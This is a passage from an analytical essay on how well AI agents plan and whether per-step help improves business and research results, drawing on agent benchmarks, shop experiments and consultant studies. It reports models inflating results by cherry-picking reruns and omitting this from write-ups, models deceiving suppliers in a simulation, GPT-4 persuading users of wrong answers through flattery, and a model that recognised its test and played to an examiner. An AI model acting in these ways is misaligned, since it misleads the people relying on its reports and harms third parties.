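The reason to distrust ratings of plans on paper still applies to newer models. Felder and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Balepur, Shu and colleagues in which the plans people preferred were not reliably the ones that helped them do the task. Expert ratings are still useful, especially for ruling out obviously hopeless proposals. But if experts like newer models' proposals more, the reason could be better ideas or better writing.

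### Research without an answer key

In two tests from 2026, agents had to come up with an approach and carry it out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the agents' two attempts and rejected both.

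Those authors know better than an ordinary reviewer which plausible answers fail, because they have probably tried some of them. They may also judge an approach more harshly if it differs from theirs. With only two questions, the study can't show how often agents would succeed, but it separates two abilities that most tests mix together. A follow-up post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes the agents' weakness as a lack of creativity and judgement, and leaves open whether more targeted training could overcome it. The post also promises regular repeats, which could provide the missing comparison across generations.

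*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and at similar running times the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying known methods. According to Owen's full report (2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

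Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Repeating runs raises the best score because scores vary by chance. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's average score, even if the method is useless. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's left them out.

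Such write-ups damage later plans as well as the record of what happened. A research leader who believed them would put more money into a method that does nothing. Because someone has to check every result, the agent also saves her less time than its output suggests.

The task was easier for newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, but they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the known method without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. It had the right idea, but either made mistakes in carrying it out or misjudged when to persist. Whether to persist is a planning decision that nobody could have put in the original plan.

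This also shows why generations of models are hard to compare this way. Once a model has learned the answer, the test no longer measures invention, so each generation needs a new problem. Epoch AI would then have to work out whether a higher score came from a more inventive model or an easier problem.

### Longer tasks and the choice of goals

METR's November report gives the strongest reason to expect rapid change. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend could be an underestimate if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, because the harder tasks would then look shorter than they are for other people.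 ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility without more data.

To finish 27 hours of skilled work, an agent has to break the job into parts, do them in a workable order and notice when an approach is failing. So agents have become better at planning within an assignment. Games provide similar evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

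In both cases somebody else had chosen the goal. Suppose instead that the registrar lets her agent propose 20 features for the catalogue, and 10 are worth having. She can't tell which 10, so the agent attempts them all.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals worth having | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of finishing a feature | 40% | 90% |
| Useful features finished | 4 | 9 |
| Useless features finished | 4 | 9 |

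The museum benefits from the newer agent, which more than doubles the number of useful features. But the agent is no better at choosing features, and the museum must now maintain nine that benefit nobody. The number of completed features would rise from 8 to 18, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of better plans. Better execution alone could also explain the fall in interventions and debugging on software projects, so that fall doesn't show that plans have improved either.

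The two abilities may grow at different speeds because reinforcement learning needs a way to score results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that a computer can score code and mathematics automatically, but success in choosing a research direction is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

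METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that models improved on these hard-to-score tasks too, but from a low level. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The number of useful designs can stay at zero even if the best designs go from hopeless to nearly good enough. It could then rise quickly once designs become good enough to use.

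Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that AI is getting better at such work. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch uses for human work. The 11 tasks in the October test differed from Ho's and ranged from designing graphics to planning research projects, so the average doesn't show how good the plans were. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models still fell short of an employee.

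A direct test would hold execution fixed. Researchers could collect plans from three generations of models, hide which model wrote each one, and have the same agent carry out all of them. If projects based on the newer plans did better, the improvement couldn't be due to execution. Si and colleagues used a similar design to compare human and AI ideas, which they randomly assigned to the same pool of researchers to carry out.

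Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that agents have improved far more at reaching goals than at choosing them. That weakens Dai's case for letting an AI overrule people about what a project is for. His argument is stronger for decisions within a project, such as how to organise the search code, where the registrar's ideas may already be worse than her agent's.

### A year with a vending machine

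Business simulations come closer to testing a whole plan because the score depends on the final result. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and deal with complaints. A bad decision early on can leave it short of cash months later. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

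Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three new models in September. Together, the two pages give these results for successive models from three companies.

| Company | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428; GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: $10,937 | Opus 5: $11,182; Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
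| xAI | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

OpenAI's models improved by half or more. Anthropic's models hardly changed and then got worse, but with so few runs this may be chance. Opus 5's average is uncertain by about $2,100 either way, more than its lead over Opus 5.5. The table gives little evidence that every new model runs a business better, although new models have improved steadily on software tasks.

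Claude Fable 5.2 later ranked only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on posts by Andon Labs. The model identified the task as a test and recalled the paper that described it. It treated a supplier's going out of business as a possible trap, and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly.

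Fable 5.2 had some reason to be suspicious, since the simulation does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt. But it planned with an examiner in mind as well as the business, so its low score is poor evidence of how it would run a real shop. The score may not be good evidence of weak planning either, because caution is sensible for someone who thinks every supplier might be a trick.

High scores need to be interpreted with the same care, because an owner who looked only at the bank balance would mistake some deception for good management. Andon Labs reports that all three of the models it added in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might sue or stop delivering.

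The simulation also fixes the most important choice, what kind of business to run. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* leaves that choice to the models and has them run the businesses in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results, from early December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

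One idea was a service called Same Day Funeral Programs, which at one point had made two sales and lost $503. The idea may be bad, or it may be decent but not yet known to customers. Most new businesses would also show a loss after 77 hours. The result gives no reason to think that models choose businesses well, but it would take months of trading to show that they choose badly.

### Plans that are easier to approve

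As plans improve, the person reviewing them has less reason to look for faults, and she may approve an unsound plan that she would once have caught. Suppose 30% of the plans the registrar used to receive were unsound and she caught 60% of those, so she approved an unsound plan 12% of the time. If a new model halves the share of unsound plans to 15%, but she relaxes and catches only 10% of them, she approves an unsound plan 13.5% of the time. Her project is slightly worse off, even though the plans are much better. To benefit from the new model, she has to catch more than a fifth of the unsound plans.

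Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners and found some signs of such relaxation. Six skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some expected to catch problems later by inspecting the result. Another barely reviewed the finished code because he had already seen the plan. A developer who uses each review as a reason to rush the other examines neither the plan nor the code properly.

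Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to prevent this by changing how an agent presents its plan. The tool makes the agent list its assumptions, explain its main decisions and say how it will check each part. The 16 developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes when they used Waypoint (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), and 15 of the 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, and they didn't rate the plan as significantly more correct. Felder and colleagues also cite earlier research in which plausible plans led people to trust an agent when they shouldn't have.

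But the developers also did more to direct and check the work with Waypoint. They made 15 requests to correct or add to what the software should do, compared with 7 in the ordinary mode, and 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6. They and the agent spent 18 minutes on review and revision instead of 8. Their confidence may also have been partly justified, because agents carried out 31 of the 33 checkable commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 for ordinary plans.

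A clearer layout can evidently make people more critical and more confident. The study can't show whether the developers became critical enough, because the researchers didn't plant a serious flaw to see who would find it. In 7 of the 32 planning sessions, the developer raised nothing about the plan. The quiz could also have missed a modest gain in understanding, because it was short and the developers had never seen the software before.

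Readers can't see some flaws in a plan, however well the agent presents it. One interviewee received a plan that depended on a connection between two systems. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's documents. Another interviewee said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". Better models will probably make fewer of the mistakes a reader can spot on the page, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes will come from constraints like these.

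The registrar's predecessor may have promised a donor that the museum would never show a particular mask online. If nobody wrote that promise down, no model can include it in its plan. Waypoint requires the agent to state which files and systems it inspected and which it couldn't reach. That statement would at least remind the registrar that the plan is based on written records, and she could then call her predecessor before approving it.

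## Strategy and business results: whether help with each step adds up

Most studies of strategy work end once participants make a recommendation, but a few track a business's financial results for months. These studies can show whether an assistant that improves each memo and answer also leaves the business better off.

### Consultants who used GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an influential early test at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly chose which of 758 consultants could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing and launching a product. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

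The researchers also chose a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, in which consultants had to combine a company's figures with notes from interviews. Consultants without GPT-4 got the right answer 84% of the time, and those with it 60–70%. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between what a model can and can't do. It is hard to see because tasks that look equally difficult may fall on opposite sides of it.

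GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve that case, but people may still work with newer models in the same ways. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 244 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment. Each consultant wrote a memo to the chief executive, and the researchers (lead author Steven Randazzo) scored it on whether it named the right brand and how persuasive it was. Nobody told the consultants how to work with the model, and they settled into three styles.

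| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who chose what to do | Consultant | Consultant | GPT-4 |
| Who chose how to do it | Largely GPT-4 | Consultant | GPT-4 |
| Accuracy | Lower than centaurs | Highest | Lower than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | High | High | Lower |

Cyborgs divided the work much as people do in the average Claude Code session, where the user makes most of the planning decisions and the agent makes most of the others. This division protects people less in strategy work, because the choice of method can determine the answer. Suppose the registrar asks an assistant which of two collections the museum should promote. Last year, visits to the costume pages rose from 9,000 to 10,000, and visits to the coin pages rose from 500 to 1,500. Costumes lead on total visits, coins lead on percentage growth, and the two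 tie on extra visits. If the assistant picks the measure, it in effect picks the collection, even though the registrar chose the question.

The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they were already better analysts. There were also only about 34 centaurs. The study therefore can't show that a self-automator would do better if her manager told her to work like a centaur. Candelon and colleagues still recommend that style for important decisions where accuracy matters most.

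Over a quarter of these consultants handed over the whole task, even though they were ambitious and knew that researchers were watching. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* that this is far more common in many ordinary workplaces. Nobody in the study let GPT-4 choose what to do and then did the work themselves.

According to the researchers, self-automators also learned nothing about the business problem or how to use AI. This matters little on a task of a few hours, but more on a project of several months.

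### When checking turns into an argument

Some of the cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work, as managers usually advise, and its replies sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a related study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to verify GPT-4's advice on a similar investment decision. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies by type of persuasion.

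When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant pressed on, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be more open, but kept the recommendation. In response to further questions, it used a wider mixture of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly talk of what "we" had achieved. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

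A model with the right answer ought to defend it, so a firm defence is not a fault in itself. The trouble is that GPT-4 also defended wrong answers, which made its defence nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose it is right 70% of the time, and defends its answer 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. After hearing a defence, a consultant should put the chance that it is right at

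(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 71%.

The whole exchange justifies one percentage point more trust in the model, so a consultant who comes away convinced has gained much more confidence than the evidence supports. She would learn more by recalculating a few figures from the spreadsheet herself. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and suggest that companies use separate models to criticise the first one's work, though these may miss the same errors.

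These consultants advised a made-up company, so nobody could find out whether their advice would have worked. Other experiments have the same limit. For instance, *The Cybernetic Teammate* studied how AI can let one person produce work of a team's quality, as Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute puts it, but a good proposal doesn't guarantee sales.

### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

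For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small firms in Kenya, in trades such as food, farming and car washing, for a five-month experiment in 2023. Half of the owners, chosen at random, could consult a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The others got links to business training guides, which they seem to have ignored, so this group fairly represents owners without help. Four out of five participants had never used a generative AI tool before.

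On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But among owners whose businesses were in the weaker half before the experiment, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. In the stronger half, owners with the adviser may have done more than 15% better. Otis and colleagues are more confident that the adviser affected the two halves differently than that it helped the stronger half.

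*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that stronger and weaker owners asked similar numbers and kinds of questions and got similar advice. There was little sign that the stronger owners did better because they asked better questions. The adviser gave everyone some generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or paying for advertising, along with others that fitted the business. Weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic ones, while stronger owners picked out ideas that suited them. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and the owner of a car wash sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

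This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The experiment randomly assigned who got the adviser, but owners chose which advice to follow, and they may have had good reasons for their choices. For example, an owner with no savings can cut a price today but can't buy stock for a new line of business.

The same advice can also be worse for a weaker business. If an owner makes a profit of m on each item and cuts the price by d, she has to multiply her sales by

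m / (m − d)

to earn as much as before. Suppose two shops sell an item for 100 shillings and both cut the price by 10. The first shop pays 50 shillings for the item, so its profit per item falls from 50 to 40 and it needs to sell 25% more. The second pays 80, so its profit falls from 20 to 10 and it has to sell twice as many. Two owners with equally good judgement could both follow the advice, and only the second might be ruined by it.

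One conversation from the study shows how a series of sensible answers can fail to help a business. A milk seller whose business was in the weaker half had raised his prices after his supplier did, and had lost customers. The adviser suggested explaining the increase, adding small gifts and selling smaller quantities. The seller then asked what else he could sell, and chose other dairy products from the adviser's list. When he couldn't find a reliable supplier and his customers disliked the new products, the adviser told him how to look for suppliers and collect feedback. When he reported that yoghurt had failed, it proposed cheese, home delivery, milk-based snacks, more wholesale business and training workshops.

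Each reply answered the question he had just asked, but none addressed whether a shop losing customers over the price of milk should be adding products at all. The researchers had instructed the adviser to find out about a business before making suggestions, but in this conversation it made suggestions immediately. They had also warned owners that its advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow, but the warning evidently didn't protect everyone.

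A newer model might ask better questions, but being better at a task doesn't necessarily make a model a better adviser on it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did seven realistic work tasks with how much their guidance helped another worker do them. The model that did the tasks best lost to others as an adviser on five of the seven. On three tasks, the worker did better without guidance than with any model's guidance. On average, only one model's guidance improved the worker's results.

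That is a reason not to assume that the Kenyan result no longer holds. But it doesn't repeat the experiment, because a benchmark task ends when the work is handed in, while a business owner has to live with the outcome and can come back with another question.

### Project Vend: discounts on request

Letting a model run a whole business is a stronger test of whether good individual answers add up to good results. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent about a month running a small shop (a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment) in the company's San Francisco office. The model was told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop and played the part of wholesalers.

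The shop lost money, in large part because the model agreed to so much. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if they were 99% of the customers, the model called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

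The losses are easy to miss when looking at one sale at a time. If a cube costs the shop $80 and sells for $100, a 25% discount lowers the price to $75, which pleases the customer but loses the shop $5. With more of these discounts, the shop's customer satisfaction record would improve while it ran out of money faster.

Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. That can't explain every mistake, because the model also failed to grant a request that would have been profitable. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

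The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, ran the shop and its new branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. The model could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Anthropic counts such procedures among its most effective changes. But Anthropic changed several things at once, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

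Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one lost the shop the full value of the sale. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper.

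People still occasionally had to rescue the business. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shop also made its profits with a person involved in every purchase, because the agents had no access to a payment system.

Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who had no stake in keeping it running. They persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

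Project Vend is weaker evidence against next-step help than it may appear. The discount requests came from customers, while the owners had asked for a profit. An agent that served its owners' wishes would have refused most of those requests. The shop does show that a model trained to please whoever is speaking can neglect an aim that somebody else set weeks earlier. The registrar's catalogue could suffer the same problem if curators, donors and volunteers can all send requests to her agent.

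### AI-run shops and cafés in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to running businesses in ordinary premises, with mixed results. An agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco. One of the company's founders said "she can do all of those tasks individually", such as buying stock, setting reasonable prices and finding staff, but wondered whether making a profit needed something more strategic. The Retail Owners Institute, which quotes the remark, thought it obvious that it did and was amused by the doubt.

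In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted. The dismissal may have been reasonable, but a manager who forgets her own rules can make a series of defensible decisions without following a consistent policy. According to Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a reporter visited the shop a month later and found no customers and a business that was losing money fast.

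The company's café in Stockholm started better. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. After two weeks business was booming, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But Mona had also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

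Strong sales are evidence in Mona's favour, and many people who run new cafés also order the wrong things. But two weeks is too short to tell whether the business is good or customers were just curious to see a café run by an AI, and sales alone don't show whether it made a profit. An AI also ran the San Francisco shop, which had no customers when the reporter called in September.

### Feeling faster and being faster

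Software offers far more data than a handful of shops, and it shows a similar gap between activity and results. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. In an essay on AI coding tools, Dubach treats this 39-point gap as the trial's central result.

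A developer may easily notice forty lines of code appearing at once but overlook the minutes she spends waiting for them, reading them and correcting them. If so, help that feels useful at every step can still make the whole task slower. The trial involved early-2025 tools and people who knew their projects extremely well, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about the speed of current agents. The gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and the measured results is a more lasting reason for caution.

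METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but concluded the following February that it could no longer trust the method. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and some who took part withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found an overall speed-up of about 6% in the data, and 25% for the developer who gained most, though the true figures were probably higher.

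Keeping tasks out of a study can greatly change the average saving it measures. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 50 of a developer's 100 tasks and makes no difference to the other 50, so the average saving is 25%. If she keeps 40 of the first 50 out of the study, it includes 10 tasks with a saving of 50% and 50 with none, and the average drops to about 8%.

METR points out that many developers now also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If three tasks would each take an hour by hand, and agents take 90 minutes on each but work on all three at the same time, the developer finishes in half the time, but a trial that timed single tasks would find a 50% slowdown. METR now thinks newer models speed developers up materially, but it no longer has a reliable way to measure by how much.

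### More code, slightly more software

Even a developer who really is faster may not finish many more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first generation completes lines as the developer types, the second has agents that work alongside the developer, and the third has agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the estimated level of each kind of output after a developer had adopted all three generations, with the level before adoption set to 1.

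| Output | Level after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers package for others to use, rose by only 30%. About 13 times as many lines of code went into each release as before. Some of the extra code may have improved the releases in ways that a count wouldn't show. But lines of code are a poor measure of value, since agents can write a lot of code that adds nothing useful.

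Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this work. Economists express this with an "elasticity of substitution", which here comes out at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model shows what such a low number implies. Let X be the amount of AI-assisted output at one stage and H the human effort that the next stage needs. If both matter equally, the amount of finished work is

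Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Start with X and H both at 1, so that Y is 1. If X rises to 2.8 and people put in no more effort, Y rises to 1.24. If X becomes infinite, Y still only reaches 1.26. At that point, better coding agents are almost useless unless people do more of the remaining work or agents take it over too.

The researchers did not assign the tools at random, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To reduce this problem, they compared each adopter with someone who had been similarly active at the same time the year before. They also found no comparable effects from adopting coding tools without AI. The study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, where the results could differ.

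Released software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may have been poor, or good apps may have become harder to find among so many, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

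A developer could be productive all year by every measure she sees while working and still publish an app that nobody uses. Managers at the firm that doubled its pull requests would have needed to measure what customers gained to know whether the target had been worth meeting.

### Whether serving the next request is enough

Help with each step isn't enough by itself. The Kenyan adviser answered the questions that owners asked, but the weaker businesses ended up worse off than they would have been without it. It may have been enough for the stronger businesses, because their owners could judge which answers suited them. Such help seems to depend on a person who can already tell a good step from a bad one, and the people who most need help are less likely to be able to do that.

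Christiano's proposal is more demanding. His agent would act on what the owner would want next if she had thought for a long time, and an owner with thin margins who had done so would probably not want to cut prices. None of the systems in these studies was built to predict that, so their failures don't refute him. They do show that his agent would need to know a lot, because predicting what a struggling shopkeeper would conclude on reflection requires knowing the state of her accounts and roughly what a successful shopkeeper knows.

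Dai could fairly cite the Kenyan result as support, since the owners' own choices seem to have been the weak point. There is less support for his remedy of handing the decisions to the AI. The weaker owners would have been handing them to the same adviser whose suggestions they should have resisted, and consultants who handed everything to GPT-4 were less accurate than those who kept control. The AI-run shop in San Francisco was losing money even with a much more recent model. The result would be different with an AI that reliably chose better than its owner, but these studies give no example of one.

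Between answering each request and taking over the plan, an assistant can also tell people what their requests add up to. Suppose twelve of the museum's departments each ask the registrar's agent for one more field in every catalogue record, such as the maker's birthplace or the type of varnish. Filling in a field takes a volunteer 30 seconds. With 30,000 records, each request costs

30,000 × 30 seconds = 250 hours,

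and all twelve cost 3,000 hours, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. An agent that adds the fields one by one will please every department and leave the museum with a catalogue that its volunteers can't finish. An agent that reports the running total with each new request leaves the decision to the registrar, and she can make it before the third field rather than after the twelfth. This is still help with the next step, but somebody has to have told the agent that finishing the catalogue matters.
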